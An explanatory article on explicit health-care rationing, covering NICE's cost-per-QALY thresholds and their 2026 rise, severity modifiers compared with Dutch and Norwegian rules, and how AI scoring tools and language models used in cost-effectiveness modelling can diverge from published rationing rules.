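# Keeping AI decision support faithful to public rules for rationing health care

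## How health systems ration by explicit rules, and where AI enters

Health care rationing means sharing out limited money, staff, beds and donor organs among people who could all benefit from them. Every health system does this. Some countries ration much of their care by price, and almost all ration some of it through waiting lists and doctors' private judgement. Several countries have added explicit rules, in which an authorised body publishes in advance how much health a treatment must deliver for its cost and, sometimes, whose health counts for extra. England's rules fill a 193-page manual. Hospitals, insurers and drug companies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to score patients, order queues and build the economic case for treatments. Using this software also involves trading one person's health against another's, usually at an unstated rate.

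A fixed budget makes rationing unavoidable. *Priority-setting for achieving universal health coverage* starts from the premise that needs and demands exceed the resources available, and describes setting priorities as deciding how high to place "a service, a service development or an individual patient". When a hospital starts buying a more expensive drug out of the same budget, the extra money comes from other care, perhaps a community nursing post or a run of hip operations, and the people who would have had that care lose some health. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost. Usually nobody can identify the people who lose, although doctors can name the patients who gain from the drug.

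In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) weighs the gain against the loss when it appraises treatments for the National Health Service (NHS). NICE does not set the NHS budget, but its recommendations commit part of it, because local buyers of care must normally fund a recommended treatment within three months. Outright refusals are uncommon, as NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year.

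### The price of a year of healthy life

Comparing a cancer drug with a hip operation requires a common unit of health. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or an equivalent amount of longer life in poorer health. An analyst gives each state of health a utility, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Multiplying the utility by the years a patient spends in that state gives the number of QALYs. In the manual for its committees, NICE (2026) asks that patients describe their own health, preferably on a standard questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and that a representative sample of the UK public value the states they describe. The utilities therefore already reflect a public judgement of how bad constant pain is compared with being unable to walk.

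Take an invented treatment for a serious illness.

| | Current care | New treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lived | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Utility of each year | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| QALYs (years × utility) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost per patient | £10,000 | £52,000 | £42,000 |

(A real appraisal would also discount future costs and health by 3.5% a year.) The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs. Here it is £42,000 ÷ 1.5, or £28,000 per QALY. Whether that is good value depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold (λ), the most the health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. NICE uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000, which was £20,000 to £30,000 until the government raised it in 2026.

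The same comparison can be put in units of health. Net health benefit is the QALYs gained minus the QALYs that the money would have produced elsewhere:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ λ)

At λ = £25,000, the £42,000 would have bought 1.68 QALYs for other patients, so the net health benefit is 1.5 − 1.68 = −0.18 QALYs. If a thousand people are treated, they gain 1,500 QALYs while other patients lose 1,680. If λ is £35,000 and the drug's cost and benefit stay the same, other patients lose only 1.2 QALYs per person treated, and the net health benefit is 0.3.

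For a treatment that adds health, an ICER below λ and a positive net health benefit are the same test, as *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out. The ratio misleads when a treatment is cheaper but less effective. Suppose another treatment saves £42,000 and loses 1.5 QALYs. Its ICER is also £28,000, which is above a λ of £25,000, but its net health benefit is +0.18 QALYs because the savings buy more health than the patients lose. This is one reason NICE wants both figures, with net health benefit calculated at each end of the range.

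In practice, NICE's committees apply no exact cut-off, because nobody has complete figures on the costs and QALYs of everything the NHS might displace. Below £25,000 per QALY, a recommendation normally rests on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Above that, committees give more weight to other considerations. By default a QALY counts the same whoever receives it, though committees may give extra weight to gains for severely ill people and may apply the threshold range flexibly where a treatment substantially affects health inequalities. A threshold that a government sets as policy may also differ from the true opportunity cost, in which case using it as λ makes the estimate of net health benefit inaccurate.

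### Three levels of decision

Researchers classify priority-setting decisions by the level of the health system at which people make them. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* uses the usual terms: macro for national decisions, meso for regional or hospital decisions, and micro for decisions by clinicians treating patients. At the macro level, a body such as NICE decides which treatments the system funds. Regional and hospital managers then decide how many operating lists, scanners and nurses there will be, and clinicians decide which patient comes first.

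The middle of this chain gets less study than its ends, although it controls much of the money. England's former primary care trusts controlled about 80% of the NHS budget, and Kenya's counties controlled about 60% of their country's health budget in 2016–17. Decisions higher up also limit the ones below. *Rationing is a reality in rural physiotherapy* describes this pattern in one profession, where therapists choose whom to treat, and how often, within the limits set by funding and staffing decisions.

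NICE's cost-per-QALY threshold belongs to the macro level. When the new range came in, NICE applied it only to technology appraisals, the evaluations that lead to funding decisions, and was waiting for the government to say whether it would also apply to the rest of its guidance. The threshold therefore directly affects which drugs the NHS buys, but it affects staffing and queues mainly through the money left after those purchases.

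### What the software produces

AI decision support is software that predicts, ranks or recommends to inform a decision that people make or approve. For rationing, it is best sorted by the output it gives the person deciding.

Some systems give each patient a score that estimates a risk or the benefit of acting. Health Innovation North West Coast, an NHS-linked body, supported a 12-month trial of one such system at three hospital trusts in Cheshire and Merseyside. The software, made by C2-Ai, scored every patient waiting for planned surgery using an established surgical risk score and many other factors, including social ones. A high score identified patients who stood to fare much worse if their surgery was delayed until it became an emergency, but staff still had to decide how to use the scores.

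A ranking puts the whole queue in order. The software must combine several factors into one score, using weights that its designers choose or that an optimiser finds by searching for the best result in a simulated queue. University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire built a tool called HEARTT that ranks patients by clinical, social and demographic information and time waited. HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, gave the trust an award for it. In an account published by the Strategy Unit, an NHS analysis team, the tool's makers concede that the next version cannot rely on numbers alone and that the algorithm will need "a series of values-based judgements". They sought these judgements from local residents. Ipsos' *Prioritising the elective care waiting list in Coventry and Warwickshire* describes how about 50 residents spent 12 hours over two weeks discussing which factors, beyond clinical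 condition and length of wait, should move a person up the list.

AI also enters through language models, which are trained on text and give advice in ordinary language by answering questions and drafting documents on request. Enriquez et al. (2026), in *Updating CMV protocols in lung transplant patients*, had Microsoft Copilot write a hospital protocol for preventing a viral infection after lung transplants and compare the costs of different strategies. They found the protocol unfit for immediate use but the cost analysis accurate. A hospital that trusted the finding about costs could end up choosing between drug regimens based on a language model's calculations.

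AI is already involved in decisions about patients' care, though the kind of AI is not always clear. The NHS App is due to use AI to direct people to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 200,000 people in the first year and reports health leaders' doubts about the evidence. In the United States, Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for people over 65, is piloting AI review of certain procedures in six states. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes an 83-year-old Seattle man whose doctors asked three times for a steroid injection as part of a back procedure. Medicare refused each time, and he learned only at the third refusal that AI had made the decision.

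### Language models in health economic modelling

Language models are also used earlier in the process, to help calculate the ICER itself. No trial follows patients for long enough to measure a lifetime of costs and QALYs, so analysts write a simulation, called a cost-effectiveness model, that moves imaginary patients between health states year by year and adds up their costs and QALYs. Companies submit these models to NICE, and outside academic groups critique them. A language model that helps write one affects the ICER that the committee compares with λ, but does not change λ itself.

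*Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling* (Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether GPT-4 could program published models. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) reports the fullest trial by a rationing body. In one exercise, the firm Estima Scientific gave language models a written outline and a spreadsheet of inputs from an existing NICE model and had them rebuild that model in code. The rebuilt versions reached the same conclusion about cost-effectiveness as the original, with three errors in 1,500 lines. But their total costs and QALYs differed from the original's by 23% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and GPT-4o could not complete the task. Estima attributed most of the gap to differences in assumptions and approach rather than faulty code.

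The effect of an error that size depends on where it falls. If every cost and QALY total in the invented example above were 23% too high, the error would cancel and the ICER would stay at £28,000. If only the new treatment's QALYs were 23% too high, its gain would rise from 1.5 to about 2.3 and the ICER would drop to roughly £18,200, well under the threshold. Agreement on one conclusion is therefore only weak evidence that there will be agreement on the next.

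Those models are now old, and newer ones do better. Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, gave ChatGPT 5 a published paper on the antidepressant venlafaxine and got working code at the first prompt. The code did not reproduce the published results. Asked what the paper had left out, ChatGPT identified the relapse rate on placebo, background mortality and the price of the drug, and offered to estimate values that would fit. With those values the results matched. They could hardly have failed to, since the fitting aimed at that match, and it leaves open whether the three numbers are right. (Three of the four authors work for Viatris, which sells venlafaxine.)

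Modellers routinely have to estimate unknown numbers, a step called calibration. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) gave this whole task to a language model. Their simulation of anal cancer needed ten probabilities, one per age group, that a pre-cancerous lesion would heal by itself. The language model proposed a set, read how far the simulated cancer rates were from the real ones, and tried again. After 16 runs, its typical error was about 27 times lower than a standard optimiser's after 110. But the probabilities it settled on jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes little clinical sense, and they still fitted the cancer data closely, so the data alone could not rule them out. The pattern became plausible only after the researchers added a written instruction that healing must not become likelier with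 age.

It is hard to know how much of this already reaches NICE. For a November 2026 conference paper, *Infrequent and Limited to Literature Reviews*, Yap, Awasthi and colleagues searched the documents behind 142 cancer submissions that NICE published between 2022 and 2025. They confirmed AI use in five, always for reviewing literature and never for the economic model. Companies probably use AI more than they disclose, because NICE says in its 2026/27 plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, that it believes industry is using AI for several parts of this work. NICE promises a methods framework by March 2027. Meanwhile, its *HTA Lab projects* page lists a pilot in which a company redoes an old submission with AI help and another in which reviewers critique an AI-assisted submission, both kept separate from live decisions. *The Future of AI-Enabled Health Technology Assessment*,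 by Merchant, Yosef and colleagues, all at NICE, reports that AI reasoning is not yet ready for routine use in judging the evidence.

### Where a system and the rule can disagree

Each of these outputs settles a trade-off, and the public rule, meaning the thresholds and weights that an authorised body has published, may settle it differently. Suppose that operating now instead of later cuts one patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points and another's by 5, and that the first can expect 4 more QALYs if she survives and the second 20. A score based on risk puts the first patient ahead. A rule that counts QALYs equally puts the second ahead, since the expected gains are 0.4 and 1.0 QALYs. A ranking that weighs social circumstances against weeks of waiting also fixes how much each counts, as does a language model that recommends one patient over another, whether or not anyone chose those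 weights. A system's implied weights are those that would explain its choices, and the system is faithful when they agree with the public rule within a stated tolerance. Software that works correctly and predicts both patients' risks perfectly can still rank them in the opposite order from the public rule.

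## What makes a threshold publicly deliberated, and whether AI should follow it

A hospital that finds its software ranking patients in a different order from the public rule has reason to correct the software only if the public rule should take precedence. The ranking could instead follow surveys of what members of the public prefer when asked without preparation, or the conclusions citizen panels reach after hearing evidence and debating it. A developer who promises a system "aligned with society's values" could mean any of these three standards, which sometimes differ.

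Paul Dolan, Richard Cookson and Brian Ferguson measured one such gap in 1999. In their study, 60 patients from general practices in North Yorkshire met twice in small groups, two weeks apart. At the start, about half of them wanted smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs to have lower priority for care. After the discussions many had changed their minds, so an AI system that copied their opening answers would have penalised smokers based on views they no longer held.

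Tick-box answers are also easy to misread. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises 203 responses to a consultation on giving ministers power over NICE's threshold. When asked, 57% disagreed that this power should be limited to the threshold. Some of them, businesses in particular, wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods, but the written comments showed that a considerable number had ticked "disagree" because they wanted ministers to have no such power at all. The 57% figure therefore doesn't show that most respondents wanted ministers to have wider control.

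The official rule already incorporates survey answers, through the public ratings used to derive NICE's utilities. Its advantage over its rivals is that it states a rate and somebody is accountable for it, so an auditor can check a system against it. Whether a system should follow the rule depends partly on how the rule was made.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known test of a rationing process comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who developed it in the late 1990s while studying how American insurers decided which new treatments to cover. Reasonable people disagree about rationing. Some would give most to the sickest and others would produce the most health in total, and no argument has brought them together. Daniels and Sabin concluded that a decision can still be legitimate if the people who lose by it can see that the process was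 fair. They called this accountability for reasonableness and set four conditions:

- Publicity: decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people, looking for terms that everyone could accept, would agree that those reasons bear on how to meet health needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
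- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

Relevance is the most demanding condition. A patient who is denied a drug may grudgingly accept the decision because the same money does more for other patients, but not because a rival manufacturer had better lobbyists. None of the four conditions requires the public to take part, so a committee of economists could meet them all by publishing good reasons and hearing appeals. Critics see this as a gap in the framework. NICE, which endorsed accountability for reasonableness in its guidance on social value judgements, also had a citizen panel.

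### What citizen panels have decided

NICE set up its Citizens Council in 2002, with 30 members chosen to resemble the population of England and Wales. They met for a few days at a time, questioned expert witnesses, and reported to NICE on one moral question per meeting. They advised that NICE should not value health more highly at some ages than at others. They later considered how severity of illness should count and when NICE should pay more than its threshold.

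In 2006 the Council considered the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger whatever the cost. Most members wanted NICE to allow for it in exceptional cases. NICE declined, reasoning that other people might then go without care they needed. An AI system would have had to depart from either NICE's decision or the majority view of a panel that had spent days on the question. Daniels and Sabin's conditions permit what NICE did, because NICE gave a public reason that a fair-minded person could accept.

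In 2017, researchers in the Netherlands had 24 citizens spend three weekends using real cases to decide which treatments basic health insurance should cover. A panel of Coventry residents had 12 hours to discuss how to order the surgical waiting list. Such panels are better at settling which considerations should count than how much each should count. A programmer who learns that residents want a patient's caring responsibilities to matter "to some extent" still has to choose a number, and that number will reflect the programmer's judgment unless somebody takes it back to the residents.

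The Citizens Council did not set NICE's threshold either. When it discussed paying more, it took the range of £20,000 to £30,000 as given.

### How the threshold rose in 2026

In the editorial *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (2026), eight health economists, including Vallejo-Torres and Edney, argue that the old threshold range came from judgement in NICE's early years, when nobody had measured what NHS spending displaced. The range then stood for more than 20 years.

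On 1 December 2025 the government announced that both ends of the threshold range would rise by £5,000, to £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. The rise was part of a trade deal with the United States. According to BMJ Group (2026), the UK won three years of zero tariffs on its exports of medicines and medical devices, and promised to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% of national income to at least 0.6% by 2036. NICE (2025) announced the change the same day and said its purpose was "to improve the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies in the UK".

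Ministers had no legal power to order the change, as one of them acknowledged in a parliamentary answer included in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). They created the power through regulations that came into force on 24 March 2026, and NICE had updated its manual by early April.

The new range covers technology appraisals already under way as well as new ones. NICE does not plan to reopen past refusals, although companies may ask for a new appraisal if they have good reason. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases keep a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000. In a January statement of intent, NICE (2026) said it had proposed using the higher range across all its guidance, but its clinical guidelines and its programme for devices and digital tools stayed on the old range when the change took effect. An AI system told to "apply the NICE threshold" therefore has to identify which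 programme its question belongs to.

Supporters of a higher threshold cite access to medicines and investment. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), which represents drug companies, had wanted the threshold doubled, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Is the government’s pricing dispute with industry affecting medicines access for patients?* notes that the range had never risen with inflation. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year. One example is Enhertu, which NICE cleared in September 2026 for a form of breast cancer after a two-year delay, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*. ABPI's *Green shoots for UK pharma investment* (2026) counts £2 billion of new investment since September 2025.

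In November 2026 the ABPI, an industry body, also estimated from early data that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The estimate counts only patients who might gain, so it cannot show whether patients as a whole would gain.

Critics worry mainly about the patients who would lose out. The health economist Ed Wilson predicts in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* that "the losers will be every other NHS patient". Wes Streeting, then health secretary, expected the deal to cost around £1 billion, while the economist Karl Claxton estimated that the threshold change alone would cost about £5 billion once its effect had fully built up. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues respond to the inflation argument by saying that a threshold meant to represent opportunity cost is not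 a price index. They argue that it should move when the NHS becomes better or worse at turning money into health, and that nobody had shown such a change.

### The new range against the four conditions

The threshold and the aim behind it are public, but the calculation that should connect them is missing. The UK government assessed the regulations before they passed but did not quantify their impact, reasoning that any effects would come from a later ministerial direction and not from the power to give one. It then withheld its assessment of the trade deal, arguing that publication could harm international relations and commercial interests. In September 2026, after repeated requests for the document had failed, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate.

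Relevance is harder to judge. The Department of Health and Social Care calls the threshold a matter of public policy that reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation founded by the ABPI, agrees in *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* that elected ministers should arguably set it, with economic growth among their aims, but wants a transparent way of bringing evidence to them. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, however, recall that NICE once studied whether to pay extra for innovation and found no moral or empirical case. Export tariffs are a proper concern of governments, but it is much less clear that a patient waiting longer for a hip operation should accept them as a reason, because the relevance condition requires reasons about meeting health needs.

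The regulations directly weakened revision and appeals by removing NICE's duty to consult on method changes that follow from a ministerial direction. In the consultation, 76% of respondents opposed the removal. The department answered that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to the elected government, but could still consult on how to carry it out. Opponents can still go to court, and Pye (2026), in *Campaigners threaten legal action over move that 'ends' NICE independence*, reported in May that two campaign groups had threatened to do so.

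Parliament was responsible for enforcement. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that a Lords committee found the explanatory material insufficient, and that a joint committee of both Houses reported an "unusual or unexpected use of the enabling power". Members tabled motions to stop the regulations. The objection period ended on 27 April, and the motions lapsed when the parliamentary session ended two days later.

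The new range therefore has legal authority but does poorly on publicity and revision, and the main reason for it is open to dispute. The public had not deliberated about the old range either, although NICE at least defended it in terms of patients' health.

### What the NHS gives up for each QALY

In 2015 Claxton and colleagues published an influential estimate of the NHS's opportunity cost. Local health bodies in England spend different amounts on conditions such as heart disease, and only part of the variation reflects how ill their residents are. The team used the remaining variation to estimate how many deaths extra spending prevents, then converted deaths into QALYs. They found that cutting £10 million from existing services loses patients 773 QALYs, or one QALY for about every £13,000.

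Of the 773, 150 come from earlier deaths. The other 623, about four-fifths of the total, are losses in quality of life. The team could not observe these directly, so they inferred them from the plausible assumption that spending which reduces deaths from a disease proportionally reduces the ill health that disease causes.

Published estimates from the same research group run from about £6,000 to £13,000. Naci (2026), who studies the effect of new drugs on population health, uses £15,000 and concludes that paying more "would represent poor value for money". The Department of Health and Social Care also values a QALY at £15,000 in its own impact assessments, roughly half the £25,000 to £35,000 it ordered NICE to use. The invented treatment from the previous section costs £42,000 more than current care and adds 1.5 QALYs. That is £28,000 per QALY, which falls within NICE's range but exceeds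 a £15,000 threshold.

| Cost of a QALY elsewhere | Origin of the figure | QALYs other patients lose | Net health benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | Lowest York estimate | 7.0 | −5.5 |
| £13,000 | Claxton and colleagues | 3.2 | −1.7 |
| £15,000 | Government impact assessments | 2.8 | −1.3 |
| £25,000 | Bottom of NICE's new range | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| £35,000 | Top of NICE's new range | 1.2 | +0.3 |

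The treatment improves the nation's health only at the top of NICE's range. Naci and colleagues applied this reasoning to drugs that the NHS funded between 2000 and 2020. They estimated that the drugs gave patients 3.75 million QALYs and caused other patients to lose about 5 million, a net loss of around 1.25 million.

Claxton and two co-authors have since applied it to the whole trade deal. They calculate that, unless the government provides new money, the deal could divert about £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036 and cause 229,000 extra deaths. Most of that spending comes from the promise about national income rather than the threshold. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that the model gives no health value to the medicines the money buys and ignores the steep fall in their prices once patents expire. It also objects that the model assumes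 the NHS would cut services of average value when it could cut the least useful ones. By the same arithmetic, the recent pay rises for resident doctors would cause 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

These objections cast serious doubt on the death toll but do less to defend the threshold. For £25,000 to be the true opportunity cost, managers short of money would have to cut mainly services that cost at least that much per QALY. The reply cites individual NHS treatments that cost more than £15,000 per QALY, but no evidence that managers cut those first.

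### Should AI advice follow the threshold?

The argument that it should has three premises:

1. The threshold reflects the health that other patients lose when the NHS spends money.
2. An acceptable process set it.
3. AI advice draws on the same budget as NICE's decisions.

If all three conditions hold, nobody has authorised the system to use a different threshold. A higher one would make unseen patients lose more health than the system's own patients gain, and a lower one would deny patients care worth having.

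Taken literally, premise 1 looks false. Every estimate above falls well below the range, and the government does not defend the range as an estimate of opportunity cost. The best reply is that a shared rate keeps decisions consistent, even if it is inaccurate. If every adviser uses the same rate, a kidney patient and a cancer patient face the same terms, whereas a developer free to pick any figure between £6,000 and £35,000 could make almost any drug look good or bad. Consistency is a strong reason to use the official range when the question is whether a drug meets NICE's rule, but a weak one when a hospital is choosing between a drug and more nurses, because a higher rate for drugs alone favours drugs. In that case, a system would serve the hospital better by also reporting the net health benefit at £15,000.

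The objection to premise 2 is that the government decided on the threshold in trade talks and backed it with an unpublished assessment. Defenders can reply that the alternatives are worse, because ministers answer to Parliament, which could have annulled the regulations, and a software company does not. If the company's engineers found the York estimates persuasive and set λ to £15,000, they would have reversed a government decision without publicity, an appeal or a vote. This reply is a good argument against secretly substituting another threshold, but it does not justify a system in describing the official one as fair or as supported by the evidence.

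Premise 3 faces the greatest practical difficulty. The NHS has one budget, but NICE's range governs what the NHS will fund, and most AI advice concerns a patient who is already being treated. Doctors owe that patient a particular duty. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them to make the care of patients their first concern, and a patient who suspects that her doctor's software is saving money for strangers has reason to distrust both the doctor and the software.

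Suppose NICE recommends the invented treatment at its average cost of £28,000 per QALY. A frail patient might expect to gain 1 QALY from it instead of the average 1.5, which makes the cost £42,000 per QALY for her. Bedside software that applied the threshold to her individually would advise against treatment. But NICE's average already included patients like her, so the software would be rationing the treatment a second time, without anyone's authority. The NHS Constitution also gives patients a right to treatments that NICE has recommended if their doctor considers them clinically appropriate.

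The best reply to the objection from the doctor's duty is therefore that public bodies decide what the NHS will pay for, and doctors do their best for each patient within those limits. Bedside software that respects this division follows NICE's decisions and leaves the threshold to NICE. If cost has removed an option, the software should tell the doctor and the patient, because a hidden rationing rule fails the publicity condition even if it meets the others.

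The division of labour breaks down for scanner slots, nursing time and places on an operating list, because helping one patient delays the next and NICE has often made no decision to follow. One doctor's duty to their patient then conflicts with a colleague's duty to another patient. The threshold cannot settle these conflicts because nobody has made it the official rule for such choices.

### The disability objection and American law

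Disability groups object to the QALY itself. A treatment might cost £200,000 and add ten years of life. For people who would live those years at a utility of 0.9, it yields 9 QALYs at about £22,000 each. For people with a lifelong disability and a utility of 0.6, the same ten years count as 6 QALYs at about £33,000 each. The cost per QALY is below NICE's range for the first group and near the top of it for the second, although people in both groups want to stay alive.

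Defenders of the QALY make two replies. The first is that disabled people have more to gain from treatments that improve quality of life, and the QALY fully counts that gain. The second is that NICE compares treatments across whole groups of patients, so it does not choose between a disabled person and a non-disabled one. Neither reply covers people who need their lives extended and whose disability no treatment will change. The second also fails for AI systems that calculate QALYs patient by patient, because they do choose between individuals and will rank the disabled patient lower whenever treatment extends both lives equally.

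The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American evaluator, publishes an alternative measure that values every added year of life equally, no matter who lives it. The measure's drawback is that a drug that adds a year of good health scores no better than one that adds a year of severe pain.

The size of the problem also depends on who rates disability, because people who have not lived with a disability usually rate it as worse than those who have. NICE uses the general public's ratings, and in 2026 it adopted a new set. In an ABPI article, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) warns that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve quality of life without extending survival. Any milder rating of ill health has that effect. If a condition's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.6, ten extra years with it count as 6 QALYs instead of 5, while a year of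 complete relief from it counts as 0.4 instead of 0.5.

In the United States the objection has shaped the law. In the early 1990s Oregon ranked hundreds of treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, based partly on a telephone survey in which about a thousand residents rated various symptoms and limitations. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992 under a law against discrimination, because it judged that the residents' answers reflected stereotypes about disabled people.

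The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide coverage or payment. Medicare would therefore break the law if it used software built around NICE's range for those decisions. A 2022 act put a related limit on the evidence Medicare may use when it negotiates drug prices. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule that bars programmes receiving its money, including Medicaid, from denying care on the basis of measures that discount the value of extending disabled people's lives. A later administration can rewrite that rule more easily than Congress can amend the two acts.

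None of this bans QALYs nationally. Researchers may calculate them and private insurers may consult them. H.R. 485, a bill to forbid their use across federal health programmes, passed the House of Representatives in February 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 without a Senate vote on it.

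## Severity modifiers and equity weights, defined and calculated

If every QALY counts equally, money goes wherever it buys the most health, even if the people who benefit were only mildly ill. Some health systems have decided to give more weight to QALYs gained by severely ill people, and have published how much more. England does this with a severity modifier, which multiplies those QALYs. NICE introduced it in 2022 to replace a 2009 rule that gave extra weight to life-extending treatments for people close to death, most of them with advanced cancer.

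### How NICE measures severity

NICE defines severity as the future health that people lose to a condition under current NHS care. It calculates the loss in two ways:

absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected with it

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the condition

Analysts set the QALYs expected without the condition at the average for people of the same age and sex in the general population. Both measures count only future health losses, so they exclude the years already lost by someone who has been ill since childhood.

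In the March 2026 edition of its manual, NICE sets these weights:

| QALY weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 QALYs |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one. A shortfall exactly on a boundary falls in the higher band. The weight multiplies the QALYs that the new treatment adds.

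Take three invented patients, each standing for the average person with some condition.

| Patient | QALYs without the condition | QALYs with it | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 0.875 | 1.2, on both measures |
| Brian | 12 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.958 | 1.7, on proportional shortfall |
| Chloe | 40 | 21 | 19 | 0.475 | 1.7, on absolute shortfall |

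(NICE discounts future QALYs before working out a shortfall. Chloe's figures are too high to be discounted ones, and her weight changes once they are replaced, as the discussion of discounting below explains. At face value they show how absolute shortfall works.)

Neither formula contains the patient's age, but age affects both through the QALYs a person can still expect. Brian has lost nearly all the health he had left, but his absolute shortfall stays under 12 because he had only 12 QALYs to lose. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024), the official guide to these calculations, uses the example of a group of patients aged 62 who could expect 11.96 discounted QALYs if they were healthy. Even immediate death would leave their absolute shortfall below the first cut-off. Chloe keeps more than half of her future health but still qualifies through absolute shortfall, because she had so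 much to lose. People reach the 1.2 band first through absolute shortfall if they could expect more than about 14.1 QALYs (12 ÷ 0.85), and through proportional shortfall if they could expect fewer. For the 1.7 band, the dividing point is about 18.9 QALYs.

The weight can determine whether the NHS pays for a drug. The invented treatment from earlier sections costs £42,000 more than current care and adds 1.5 QALYs, or £28,000 per QALY. For patients like Amara, the gain counts as 1.8 QALYs and the ICER falls to about £23,300. For patients like Brian, it counts as 2.55 QALYs and the ICER falls to about £16,500. The weight adds no actual health, so NICE asks for net health benefit both with and without it. At £25,000 per QALY, the net health benefit of Brian's treatment is 0.87 QALYs with the weight and −0.18 without it. NICE accepts that it may recommend such a treatment even though other patients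 lose more health than Brian's group gains, and it gives an ethical reason for doing so.

Because the weights rise in steps, a small error can change a patient's weight substantially. Amara is half a QALY away from the higher weight. When language models rebuilt an existing NICE model, one version's totals differed from the original's by 23%. If an error of that size lowered Amara's expected QALYs from 2.5 to 1.9, her absolute shortfall would rise to 18.1 and her weight to 1.7.

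An error in Wailoo's guide could mislead software that looks up rules. The body of the guide gives the correct formula for proportional shortfall, but the introduction describes it as the general population's QALYs divided by the patients' QALYs, which would make Amara's proportional shortfall 8. An economist would see at once that this is wrong, because a share of lost health cannot exceed 1, but a language model that retrieved only the introduction might use it.

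NICE applies the severity modifier only to medicines in ordinary technology appraisals. For devices and digital tools, committees discuss severity but don't apply a multiplier. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases also get no severity weight, but they can receive a weight based on the size of the benefit. This weight rises from 1 to 3 in equal steps as the gain increases from 10 to 30 QALYs per patient.

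### The same patients under Dutch and Norwegian rules

The Netherlands and Norway also give priority to treating severe illness, but they raise the price they will pay for a QALY instead of multiplying the QALYs. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* (Hayes, Radu and colleagues, 2024) describes both systems.

The Dutch rule uses proportional shortfall alone. The maximum price is €20,000 per QALY for a shortfall of 11–40%, €50,000 for 41–70% and €80,000 above that. Conditions with a shortfall under 10% do not, in principle, qualify for public funding. Norway also uses a single measure, absolute shortfall, but applies it less formally. A Norwegian expert committee proposed six classes, from a loss of under 4 QALYs to a loss of more than 20, with the maximum price rising from 275,000 to 825,000 kroner (about £19,300 to £58,000). The highest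 maximum price is therefore four times the lowest in the Netherlands and three times in Norway, compared with 1.7 times in England.

Taking the three patients' figures at face value, and assuming that Norway's middle classes are equally wide, the results are:

| Patient | England | Netherlands | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Weight of 1.2 | €80,000 | Class 5 of 6 |
| Brian | Weight of 1.7 | €80,000 | Class 3 of 6 |
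| Chloe | Weight of 1.7 | €50,000 | Class 5 of 6 |

Each country gives the lowest priority to a different patient. A developer who instructs a system to "give priority to severe illness" has therefore not specified which of these patients to favour. A language model trained on text about all three systems could apply any of them, or a blend that no country has adopted.

Absolute shortfall favours younger people, who have more to lose, while proportional shortfall favours older people, who can more easily lose most of their remaining healthy life. Some in the Netherlands see favouring older people as a counterweight to QALY gains, which already favour people with many years ahead of them. NICE's use of both measures limits the disadvantage to either group but makes the rule harder to explain.

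### Do the weights match public opinion?

NICE designed the modifier to be neutral in opportunity cost, meaning that the extra weight once given to end-of-life treatments would be spread over a wider range of severe conditions without displacing more care in total. It did not derive the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 from a survey. The aim of neutrality explains the overall size of the adjustment, but it is not evidence that the public would draw the lines where NICE drew them.

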